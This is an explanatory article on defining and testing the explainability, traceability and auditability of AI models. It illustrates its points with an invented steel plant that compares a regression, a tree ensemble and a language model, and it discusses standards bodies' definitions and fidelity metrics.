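# Explainability and auditability of AI models of any type

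## What do explainable, interpretable, traceable and auditable mean?

An AI model is a procedure, usually fitted to past data, that turns an input into an output such as a forecast, a recommendation or a piece of text. People who act on these outputs, or have to answer for them, often want the reasons for a particular result. They may also need to know which data and which version of the model produced it. Sometimes an outsider has to check the whole system against a law, a standard or a contract. The terms explainability, interpretability, traceability and auditability cover most of these needs. Engineers and regulators use all four fairly loosely, and some official definitions contradict each other. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge in TS 6254, their technical specification on explainability, that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency".

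### An invented steel line with three models

On the heat-treatment line of a hypothetical steel plant, workers heat a batch of parts to about 850 °C, then move it into an oil bath, which cools the steel fast enough to harden it. If the parts take too long to reach the oil, or the oil is too warm, the steel comes out soft. A laboratory can measure hardness, but only on a few samples and some hours later. So the plant uses a model to recommend whether to release each batch to the customer or hold it for inspection, and a shift supervisor makes the final decision. The plant has tried three versions of the model.

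One version is a linear regression, which multiplies each sensor reading by a fixed number (a coefficient) and adds up the results:

predicted hardness = 54 − 0.10 × (oil temperature − 60) − 0.30 × (transfer time − 10) + 0.05 × (furnace temperature − 850)

Temperatures are in °C, transfer time is in seconds, and hardness is on the Rockwell C scale that steelmakers use. If the prediction falls below 50, the recommendation is to hold.

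Another version is a boosted tree ensemble that uses the same three readings. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions ("is the oil above 78 °C?") that ends in a number. In boosting, the training software builds trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The invented line has 300 small trees, and their numbers add up to the predicted hardness. The cut-off is again 50.

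The last is a generative model, which produces new content such as text, images or code. In this example, it is a large language model that takes in the sensor readings and the notes operators type during the shift ("oil pump noisy since 14:00") and produces a recommendation with a sentence or two of reasons. For each next token, a word or piece of a word, the model computes how probable the candidates are, and a random draw then picks one of the likely ones. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, describes this random draw. Because of it, the same input can produce different outputs.

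Each of these models is only part of a system that also includes the plant's sensors, a program that cleans the readings, a screen, and a supervisor who can overrule the recommendation. ISO/IEC distinguishes the model from the system and allows that the steps and criteria behind a decision may be wholly or only partly inside the model. In the invented example, the regression only outputs a number, and a separate line of code holds any batch that scores under 50. Somebody could lower that cut-off to 49 and release more batches without changing the model.

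If the oil thermometer drops out for a minute and the cleaning program fills the gap with the last good value, even an accurate explanation of the model will include an oil temperature that nobody measured at that moment. The harm an error can cause also depends on what the system is allowed to do, and a more sophisticated model isn't necessarily riskier. The US bank supervisor OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

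### The four words

**Explainability**, as ISO/IEC defines it, is the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. Because the definition depends on the audience, a system can be explainable to its developers but not to its users. Developers can change the system, so an account of its inner workings helps them most. Loan applicants need to hear about factors they can understand and act on, and for them ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the inner workings.

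A local explanation describes how a model reached a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how it makes predictions in general. Suppose that batch 417 on the invented line left the furnace at 846 °C and took 16 seconds to reach oil at 85 °C. The regression starts at 54 and subtracts 2.5 for the warm oil, 1.8 for the slow transfer and 0.2 for the slightly cool furnace. This gives a predicted hardness of 49.5, so the recommendation is to hold. The calculation is a local explanation of that prediction. The regression formula also provides a global explanation, since it shows that ten extra degrees in the oil lower the predicted hardness of any batch by one point. For the other two versions, engineers would mostly use post hoc explanations, which they produce by analysing a model after training.

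**Interpretability** is the extent to which a person can understand the inner workings of a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the word in roughly this way, and add that interpretable models are explainable, but not necessarily the other way round. They treat both properties as matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may only get the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

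ISO/IEC defines a model as having "intrinsic interpretability" if it holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. It notes that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify, so being able to inspect a model's internals does not by itself make it interpretable. In the same specification, ISO/IEC distinguishes two kinds of "black box". Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a closed box. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, whoever has access to it. If a vendor sold the plant its linear regression as an online service and kept the coefficients secret, the model would be closed but not opaque. A language model whose parameters anyone can download is opaque even though it isn't closed.

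**Traceability** is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model version, settings and people behind it. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines it in the forward direction, as tracking a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision making. But its questions for organisations work backwards from the result. It asks whether they can trace which data the system used for a certain decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether their logs record the decision. The backward direction is more useful because someone investigating a complaint starts from the result.

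*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines **auditability** as how well an independent assessor can check an AI system against ethical, legal and technical standards at every stage of its life, and states that this does not depend on whether a system is inherently transparent or explainable. Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, so it is as much a property of the organisation as of the model. According to the High-Level Expert Group, it does not necessarily require publishing business models or intellectual property.

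Other official texts bring auditability much closer to traceability. In the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, "end-to-end auditability" is the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes in a system's lifecycle. The statement describes internal and external scrutiny as something that auditability makes possible. A plant could keep immaculate records but have no stated criteria to compare them with and no independent person to make the comparison. Its system would be traceable, but under the definition from Verma and colleagues it would not yet have what an audit needs.

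### Rationale and justification

Explainability is meant to provide "reasons", but that word is ambiguous. ISO/IEC addresses the ambiguity with a series of linked definitions. The definitions are from the text published in September 2025, and their wording is unchanged from the draft ISO/IEC circulated that March.

- A *decision process* is the set of steps and criteria by which the system analyses an input and chooses a decision among the possible outcomes.
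- A *cause* is any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. It may be the value of a reading, the absence of one, an interaction between two readings, or a step in the process itself.
- A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system's decisions rest. For a single decision it identifies causes that actually affected the process.
- A *justification* is information sufficient to choose the decision, with no assumption about which causes were at work.
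- An *explanation* is the result of expressing a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand.

Because of the "or" in the last definition, an explanation can meet it and be true, clear and sufficient to support the decision, yet have nothing to do with what happened inside the model.

Suppose the tree ensemble is in service on the invented line and predicts a hardness of 48.9 for batch 417, so the recommendation is to hold the batch. The plant's written procedure requires a hold whenever the transfer takes more than 15 seconds. The supervisor tells the customer that the plant held the batch because the transfer took 16 seconds. That statement is a justification, and it is both correct and reason enough for the hold under the procedure.

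An engineer inspects the ensemble and finds that none of the 300 trees splits on transfer time. Nearly every transfer in the training data took between 9 and 11 seconds, so splitting on that reading never improved the predictions. The engineer then reruns the model on the batch with the oil at 60 °C and everything else unchanged, and the prediction rises to 52.6. The warm oil was therefore a cause of the recommendation, while the slow transfer cannot have been, so an account that names the oil gives a rationale.

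Mistaking the justification for the rationale matters even if the model recommended holding the right batch, because it can mislead a supervisor about the next one. If batch 418 takes 16 seconds to reach oil at a normal 60 °C, the ensemble recommends releasing it. A supervisor who had made this mistake would believe that the model guards against slow transfers, and might stop checking for them.

The two can also coincide. In the regression, slow transfer did lower the prediction for batch 417 by 1.8 points. Without that loss it would have been 51.3, enough for a release. The generative version might produce the sentence "Hold: transfer time over limit", but a reader can't tell from that sentence whether the transfer time played any part in the recommendation.

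ISO/IEC defines a check called behavioural accuracy, the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually made. On the invented line, staff could apply the rule "hold if transfer exceeds 15 seconds" to a year of batches and count how often it agrees with the ensemble. Frequent disagreement would show that the rule is a poor explanation. But if slow transfers happen mostly on hot afternoons, when the oil is also warm, the rule will agree with the ensemble most of the time even if it doesn't describe how the ensemble decides. Fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does, therefore requires more than agreement on outcomes.

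### "How" and "why" trade places

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explainability has no commonly agreed definition. In proposing changes to the rules on banks' models, they use "explainability" to mean understanding why a model reached a result, such as why it recommended accepting a credit application. They use "interpretability" to mean understanding how it reached a result, such as how it determined that a property should not be insured.

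The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework that the institute is now revising, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote.

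| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | What some circles call the same concept; "intrinsic interpretability" is a narrower property of a model |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Why the model produced this output | How the model arrived at it |
| NIST | How the system made the decision | Why it did, and what that means to the user |
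| *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* | Non-experts can follow how the system works | Comprehensibility, explainability or understandability |

Swapping the two words does not quite translate NIST's scheme into the FSI paper's, because NIST ties interpretability to what an output means given the system's purpose. The regression's result for batch 417 on the invented line shows the difference. The mechanism is the subtraction from 54 to 49.5, the main reason is the warm oil, and the meaning is that these parts may be too soft for the customer and someone should test them. NIST's explainability covers the mechanism, and its interpretability covers the reason and the meaning. In the FSI paper, explainability covers the reason, interpretability covers the mechanism, and the meaning has no obvious place.

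These differences matter because people write the words into contracts and rules. If the plant's purchasing department demands an "explainable" model, a supplier could provide a description of how the model adds up its 300 trees and reasonably cite NIST in support. The buyer, who meant the word in the FSI sense, would still not know why the line held batch 417. US financial regulators, whose joint definition Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, also define explainability by how an approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which supports the supplier's reading. It is safer for the requirement to state the question the buyer wants answered and omit the word "explainable".

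### Explained but not traceable, and the reverse

A good explanation can exist without traceability. Suppose the invented line runs the linear regression and prints a slip for every held batch, showing the points lost to oil, transfer and furnace. Anyone can follow the slip. But the plant refits the coefficients every month and overwrites the old ones, and the slip has no version number. Six months later, a part from a released batch cracks at the customer's site. Nobody can establish which coefficients were used for that batch, or whether its oil temperature was a real reading or one the cleaning program filled in. The slips for the held batches were accurate when printed, but nobody can verify them now either.

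Now suppose the line runs the generative version and, for each batch, logs the sensor readings, the operators' notes word for word, the model version, the settings, the random seed, the full output, and the name of the supervisor who accepted it. The decision is traceable, because an investigator can reconstruct the whole event and may be able to replay it. But it remains unexplained, since no one can say whether the oil temperature, the remark about the noisy pump, or some quirk of phrasing led the model to recommend a hold.

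The High-Level Expert Group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* acknowledges that explaining why a model generated a particular output is not always possible. Traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities may then be required instead. The group calls these "other explainability measures", which is slightly confusing because they can make up for a missing explanation in some respects but don't supply one.

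How far records can make up for a model's opacity depends on what an auditor wants to find out. The logs and laboratory results are enough to check that no more than one released batch in a thousand fails its later hardness test, even if the inner workings of the generative model stay obscure. To check that the recommendation rests on the condition of the steel and never on which operator wrote the notes, the auditor would also have to experiment, for instance by rerunning old batches with the notes reworded. Verma and colleagues define auditability independently of explainability, but they count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing them.

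## Can one definition fit every type of model?

People who demand an "explainable" model often don't say who should understand it or what they should understand about it. One way to avoid these questions is to name a family of models. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers often declare a family, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, to be interpretable and then look for the best model within it. This relies on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it", and it doesn't establish whether every model in the family is equally easy to understand. The alternative is a definition that leaves out the model type and specifies who should understand the model and what they should understand about it.

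### A definition that names no model type

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines explainability relative to a target group and a particular aspect of the system. It also requires a means of producing the explanation in practice, which can be the system itself, another system or a human expert.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of an explainable system. All four refer to an audience and a context, and none depends on model type. The paper adds that an explanation should be provably correct and should measurably improve somebody's understanding. The requirement to improve understanding is useful. Provable correctness suits software built from a formal specification, but nobody can prove that a readable account of a large language model is correct, so requiring proof would make the definition depend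 on model type.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) gives a less demanding definition, under which a model is explainable if there is a representation of it that is accurate, in a language the audience understands, and good enough for the purpose. A model counts as "explained" only once somebody has produced and verified such a representation.

These pieces combine into a definition that works for any model:

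*A system is explainable to a stated audience, on a stated question about a stated behaviour, if somebody or something can produce explanations that meet a stated standard of success.*

The standard has to cover whether the audience understands the explanation and whether the explanation is true of the system. It doesn't cover whether the system is right about the world. As Merry and colleagues point out, a model can be explainable but wrong. Buyers can make the four entries as detailed as they need. The things to settle, according to ISO/IEC, include the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information.

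### The same claim about three models

Suppose the invented steel plant writes the following claim into a purchase contract.

- **Audience:** shift supervisors.
- **Question:** which single sensor reading, had it been different, would have turned this hold into a release?
- **Behaviour:** the recommendation for one batch.
- **Standard:** reruns of the model confirm the answer for at least 95 of 100 held batches, and supervisors who have read the explanations get at least 18 of 20 what-if questions right.

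For the linear regression, finding the answer takes a minute with a calculator. Batch 417 had a predicted hardness of 49.5, half a point short of release. Oil at 80 °C instead of 85 °C, a transfer of 14.3 seconds instead of 16, or a furnace at 856 °C instead of 846 °C would each have made up the difference.

The tree ensemble has no formula to rearrange, but an engineer can rerun it with the oil one degree cooler each time until the prediction reaches 50, say at 77 °C, and then do the same for the other two readings. Changing the transfer time never changes the prediction, because none of the trees uses it. The supervisor gets an answer as short and checkable as the regression's, so the ensemble could meet this contract too.

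The standard is harder to apply to the generative version. The same input can produce different outputs, so one rerun proves little, and the plant has to describe the model's behaviour by how often it recommends a hold. Suppose it does so in 93 of 100 reruns of batch 417, in 90 with the oil reading changed to 60 °C, and in 20 with the operator's remark about the noisy pump deleted. Then no single reading would have turned the hold into a release, and the question in the contract was the wrong one. The plant could widen it to "which reading or note". The model's written reasons would count towards the standard only if reruns supported them. If it wrote "transfer time over limit", a shorter transfer time should produce fewer holds.

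The results differ if the claim is instead that a team of engineers can identify which internal steps led to the output. Meeting this claim is easy for the regression, takes some tedious work for the ensemble, and would be much harder for the language model. Model type therefore affects how hard a claim is to meet, and by what method, but not what the claim means.

### NIST's four principles

In the NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) also avoid naming model types. They intend their principles for all AI techniques, including those without machine learning, and accept that some systems need no explanations. The last column below shows what evidence could satisfy each principle on the invented line.

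| Principle | What it requires | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | A random sample of past recommendations, each with its explanation attached |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | Supervisors predict the model's recommendations better with the explanations than without them |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process | Reruns in which a change to the cited reading changes the recommendation |
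| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Deliberately unsuitable inputs, with a count of how often the system declines to recommend anything |

The first principle is very weak, since a false or unreadable explanation satisfies it. The next two can conflict. A tornado warning that tells people to take action is easy to understand but leaves out why forecasters issued it, and a full account would be less useful to someone who has to find shelter. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the required level of detail vary with the audience. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, because a system can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer.

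The knowledge limits principle differs from the others because it concerns the system's behavior more than its explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. It should decline to name a species if the picture shows an apple or a bird too blurred to identify. In 2021, they found little work on evaluating this principle and offered no method for doing so.

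Interpretability does not prevent a model from using impossible inputs. Suppose a broken timer on the invented line records a transfer time of zero, with the oil at 60 °C and the furnace at 850 °C. The regression returns a hardness of 57, which leads to a recommendation to release the batch. Every step of the calculation is clear, but no part can move from a furnace to oil in zero seconds. The plant would have to add a range check to all three versions.

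### Fidelity, stability and simulatability

The usual measurement of fidelity captures only part of what the word means. Someone uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs, and then counts the matches:

fidelity = (cases where the prediction from the explanation matches the model's output) ÷ (all cases tested)

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this share for models that sort cases into categories. For models that output a number, it subtracts the average relative error from 1. Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is an average error, so lower is better.

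Suppose the tree ensemble on the invented line has assessed 1,000 batches and recommended holding 30 of them. Engineers propose explaining its recommendations with a simple rule that holds a batch when the oil is above 78 °C. The rule matches the ensemble on 964 of the 970 releases and 12 of the 30 holds, so its fidelity is 976 ÷ 1,000, or 97.6%.

That overall figure is high, but the rule matches only 12 of the 30 held batches, or 40%. The other 18 combined moderately warm oil with a cool furnace, and the rule leaves out the furnace. Because holds are so rare, even the worthless rule "it never holds anything" would have an overall fidelity of 97.0%.

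The version for numerical outputs can overstate fidelity even more. If the ensemble predicts a hardness of 49.5 and the explanation implies 50.5, the relative error is about 2%, so the case scores 98%. But the explanation implies releasing the batch, while the model recommends holding it. The plant should therefore measure fidelity separately for held batches and for batches close to the cut-off, and compare each figure with a trivial rule's score.

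Published papers report similar problems. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tests a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one around a particular case. The surrogate's agreement with the complicated model was much lower close to that case than across the whole neighbourhood, because most of the sampled points lay farther away, where the surrogate did better. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) describes explanations that are faithful for one group of people but not for another. Whether such an explanation reveals a model's unfairness depends more on the gap in faithfulness between groups than on the overall faithfulness score.

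An explanation can also match a model's outputs without naming the right causes. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tests for this by adding noise to the inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. A large change means that the explanation missed an input that matters. On the invented line, the rule about oil would fail this test for the 18 missed batches if someone varied the furnace temperature.

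An explanation can also match a model closely without capturing the process the model is supposed to predict. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks. In several cases, surrogates that closely matched the network were worse at predicting the real outcomes than a linear model trained directly on the data. A metallurgist therefore can't assume that an explanation faithful to the ensemble is also accurate about steel.

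**Stability** is the degree to which explanations stay the same under small changes to the input. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the measurement starts with several slightly altered copies of one case and an explanation for each, written as a list of numbers:

stability = average cosine similarity over all pairs of these explanations

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists give the inputs the same relative weights, and 0 if they have nothing in common. For batch 417, the regression's explanation is −2.5 points for oil, −1.8 for transfer and −0.2 for the furnace. With the oil half a degree warmer, the oil figure becomes −2.55 and the similarity is almost exactly 1. Suppose a post hoc method applied to the ensemble attributes the whole 3.7-point loss to oil, but after the same half-degree change gives −0.4 for oil and −3.1 for the furnace. The similarity is then about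 0.13, and a supervisor would be right to ask which explanation to believe.

A good explanation can have low stability. A tree ensemble's output can jump at a threshold, and a faithful explanation has to change with it. An explanation that names the oil as the cause for every batch is stable but often false, so stability is only meaningful alongside fidelity. A more basic requirement is that identical cases should get identical explanations, which *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) calls identity. The generative version can fail this requirement by writing a different reason on a second run.

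**Simulatability** is whether a person can work out the model's output for themselves. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict version, in which someone takes the input and the model's parameters and steps through every calculation in reasonable time. As *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes, there is no set protocol for measuring it. One workable formula is:

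simulatability = (cases where a person gets within a stated error of the model's output in a stated time) ÷ (all cases tested)

Most supervisors with a calculator could compute the invented regression's output to within 0.1 points in two minutes. If each of the ensemble's 300 trees requires three comparisons, a person has to make 900 comparisons and then add up 300 numbers, so the score would be close to zero for the ensemble and zero for the language model.

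Making a model more transparent doesn't reliably help people predict its outputs. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted the outputs of a less transparent model more accurately than those of a more transparent one, possibly because the more transparent model gave them too much information.

### Testing explanations with people and tasks

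Researchers can measure fidelity and stability without testing explanations on people, so these measures can't show whether an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

The most demanding kind, *application-grounded* evaluation, involves real users doing the real task. On the invented line, supervisors would work some shifts with explanations and some without, and the plant would count how many soft batches they caught and how many good ones they held up. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using human-written explanations as a baseline, which here might be notes from an experienced metallurgist. This evaluation is slow and expensive, but it measures the results that matter to the plant.

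*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and identify what would change it. The what-if questions in the plant's contract resemble counterfactual simulation. Both tasks suit any type of model because participants work from the explanation and don't need to inspect the model.

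*Functionally-grounded* evaluation measures a proxy for understanding, such as the number of conditions in a rule, without testing people. It is reasonable once experiments with human subjects have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. Without that evidence, a short rule may only look easy to understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim generally advise that the claim should match the evaluation. A supplier who has measured only fidelity can claim that the explanations imitate the model, but needs tests with people before claiming that they help supervisors. The test conditions should also match the conditions of use. A supervisor with a batch waiting has a minute or so, while an engineer looking for a systematic fault may have days, so an explanation that works for the engineer could fail for the supervisor.

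### Auditability as five checks

A definition of auditability can avoid model types in the same way. Verma and colleagues count reproducibility, alongside traceability and access, among the properties that make a system easier to audit. For a single decision, their requirements come down to roughly five checks, which an independent person should be able to carry out:

1. Identify the version of the model, and of the surrounding software and settings, that handled the case.
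2. Reconstruct the decision from the recorded inputs through to the final action.
3. Repeat it and get the same result within a stated tolerance.
4. Name who was responsible for the model, its settings and the final decision.
5. Compare the result with a criterion that somebody fixed beforehand.

Model type matters most for the third check. A rerun of the regression for batch 417 should return 49.5 again, apart from rounding. For the generative version, requiring identical wording may be pointless, so the plant could require the same recommendation in at least 90 of 100 reruns. If the model originally recommended a hold and only 60 reruns agree, the decision fails the check, and the plant also learns that the recommendation for this batch was close to random.

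A simple model can do worse on these checks than a complicated one. The regression fails the first check because its coefficients were overwritten, no matter how readable its formula was. The language model could pass all five if the plant kept good enough records.

The criterion has to come before the results, because otherwise the plant could choose a threshold that they happen to meet. One such criterion is that at most one released batch in a thousand fails its later hardness test, although an auditor needs many batches to apply it. Another is the contract's standard for explanations. An auditor could rerun the model for 100 held batches, give supervisors the 20 questions and report whether the supplier's claim of explainability was true.

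### Is interpretability a single property?

Lipton objects that interpretability is not a single concept that one definition can capture. He distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, where each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and from algorithmic transparency, where people understand how the training procedure behaves. Post hoc explanation differs from all three because it can be informative without showing how the model works.

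These properties can rank the same models differently. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency because their training provably reaches a unique solution. But they aren't simulatable if they have too many inputs, or decomposable if those inputs are heavily processed. A compact neural network can be easier to follow than a huge decision tree. Researchers haven't merged the properties since, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and uses Lipton's three kinds of transparency.

 

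The definition above works even if interpretability is several properties, because "explainable" has no content under it until someone fills in the four entries. Simulatability and decomposability then become answers to different questions about a system. Lipton similarly asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to fix a specific definition, and anyone making a claim about post hoc explanations to state an objective and give evidence of meeting it. The definition's drawback is that nobody can compare two "explainable" systems unless their entries match. Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones, so the standard can't rest on user satisfaction alone.

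### Is the demand misplaced?

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the term "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Treating it as the goal hides other ways to achieve those ends. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, relays that a causal account of a neural network is not a justification, just as a list of the neurons that fired would not justify a person's answer. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly observes that people who ask why a bank refused them a credit card want reasons that could justify the refusal.

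Much of this is right. If the invented plant's only aim were to keep soft steel from customers, and it could afford to test the hardness of every batch, it would hardly need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that explanation is unnecessary when errors have no significant consequences, or when long experience has shown that a system works.

But they argue that explanations are useful when people can't fully specify what they want from a system or list every way it could fail. The tree ensemble ignores transfer time, and a year of good test results might not reveal this because slow transfers are rare. An engineer who asks which readings matter finds the gap without first thinking of the right test. In a passage that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan concedes that the paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

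### No answer key

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the correct explanation for most complicated models, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. For a model with known importances, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* can count how many of the explanation's top inputs are among the model's true top inputs. Deep neural networks have no such list, so the paper uses the noise test for them instead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can all rank the same explanations differently, so the choice of measure can affect which explanations are judged more faithful.

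Engineers can partly get around this by trying an explanation method on a model whose workings they know. The plant could apply its method to the regression first and see whether it recovers the coefficients. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes such trials by Guidotti, in which methods missed relevant inputs or gave them the wrong weights. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, though, because a method that works on a regression with three coefficients may not work on a model with 300 trees.

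Merry and colleagues suggest splitting an explanation into a hypothesis about what part of a model does and the evidence for it. On their view, a list of importance scores isn't yet an explanation, because it contains no claim that could turn out false. "Batch 417 would have been released with the oil at 77 °C" is such a claim, and rerunning the ensemble once would show whether it is true. This approach needs only a way to check each claim, not a complete answer key. They consider evidence adequate if the intended audience accepts the method of checking, which is a weakness because supervisors with no statistical training might accept too little. An independent reviewer could set the method instead, and should do so before seeing which measure favours the supplier.

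## Is a linear regression always explainable?

Linear regression is the standard example of an explainable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues contrast it with deep neural networks because its equation shows how the inputs produce the output. On the invented steel line, the regression was the easiest of the three versions to explain to supervisors. But people usually want to learn about the steel as well as the formula, and they can draw wrong conclusions about the steel even from correct coefficients.

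### What a coefficient means

A linear regression has the form

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where ŷ is the prediction, the x's are the inputs, β₀ is a constant and the other β's are the coefficients. Each coefficient is the amount by which the prediction changes if its input rises by one unit and every other input stays the same. The invented regression has a coefficient of −0.30 for transfer time, so one extra second lowers the predicted hardness by 0.30 points. If the plant recorded the time in minutes, the coefficient would be −18 and the predictions would be identical. The size of a coefficient therefore can't show how important an input is unless the reader also knows the unit and how much the input varies.

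In a real plant, the other inputs may change too. Suppose engineers make the furnace 20 °C hotter. The coefficient of 0.05 implies a gain of one point, but hotter parts also warm the oil. If the oil warms by 4 °C, the prediction falls by 0.4 points, leaving a net gain of 0.6.

A coefficient doesn't establish a cause either. Perhaps heavy batches move more slowly on the crane and cool more slowly in the oil. Weight isn't an input to the regression, so the coefficient for transfer time would include some of the effect of weight. A faster crane would then improve the steel by less than 0.30 points for each second saved, even though the regression predicted well before the change.

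A coefficient's sign can also surprise people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a regression to predict apartment prices in which the total number of rooms had a negative coefficient. The coefficient compensated for the overlap between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but they note that people might have mistaken it for an error.

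*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for when such a reversal happens. For two inputs, with all variables on a common scale, the input with the weaker link to the outcome gets this coefficient:

(r_weak − r_strong × r_inputs) ÷ (1 − r_inputs²)

Here r_weak and r_strong are the two inputs' correlations with the outcome, and r_inputs is their correlation with each other. Suppose hardness has a correlation of 0.6 with furnace temperature and 0.1 with time in the furnace, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The coefficient for time in the furnace is then (0.1 − 0.18) ÷ 0.91, or about −0.09. Batches that stay in longer are slightly harder on average, but the coefficient is negative because it compares batches with the same furnace temperature.

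Analysts usually check for this problem with the variance inflation factor, which rises as the inputs become more correlated. In this example it is only 1.10, and analysts rarely worry about values below 5. They can't use it to detect a reversed sign because its calculation doesn't include how strongly each input relates to the outcome.

### Two thermometers, three equations

Suppose the invented plant has two thermometers side by side in the oil bath. They show how far the oil is above its normal temperature, and their readings, *a* and *b*, have been almost identical in every past batch. The plant wants to predict *y*, the number of soft parts per thousand. Three equations fit the past data equally well.

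| Equation | What it seems to show | Both read 10 | *a* reads 10, *b* reads 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2a | Only thermometer *a* matters | 20 | 20 |
| y = 2b | Only thermometer *b* matters | 20 | 22 |
| y = 5a − 3b | Warmth at *b* prevents soft parts | 20 | 17 |

The equations give different predictions only when the thermometers disagree, so no test on the past data can show which equation is right. When the plant refits the regression each month, tiny differences between the readings can move it from one equation to another. This would change the explanation on the supervisor's slip, even though the predictions would barely change.

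Here the variance inflation factor does give a warning. With a correlation of 0.999 between the thermometers, it is about 500. The plant could replace the two readings with their average, leaving one coefficient to explain, and set an alarm for when the readings disagree.

### A large weight on an irrelevant sensor

Suppose instead that sensor *a* picks up a magnetic signal that tracks hardness, mixed with electrical noise from the furnace. Sensor *b* hangs nearby with no steel in front of it and picks up only the noise:

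a = signal + noise

b = noise

The best model is *a* − *b*. If the signal is 5 and the noise is 3, sensor *a* reads 8, sensor *b* reads 3, and subtracting gives the signal, 5. Sensor *b* gets a weight of the same size as sensor *a*, although its reading alone carries no information about hardness.

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where the signal is brain activity and the noise might be a heartbeat. In another example from the paper, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and another has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

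Statisticians call an input like *b* a suppressor variable. It improves the predictions by cancelling noise in another input and has no relationship with the outcome itself. Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with a quantity based on the covariance between that input and the model's output:

pattern for input j = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) ÷ Var(ŷ)

In the example, the output is the pure signal, so the pattern is 1 for sensor *a* and 0 for sensor *b*. The pattern shows which sensors carry information about hardness, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that some inputs are informative only in combination, and a method that considers inputs one at a time will miss these.

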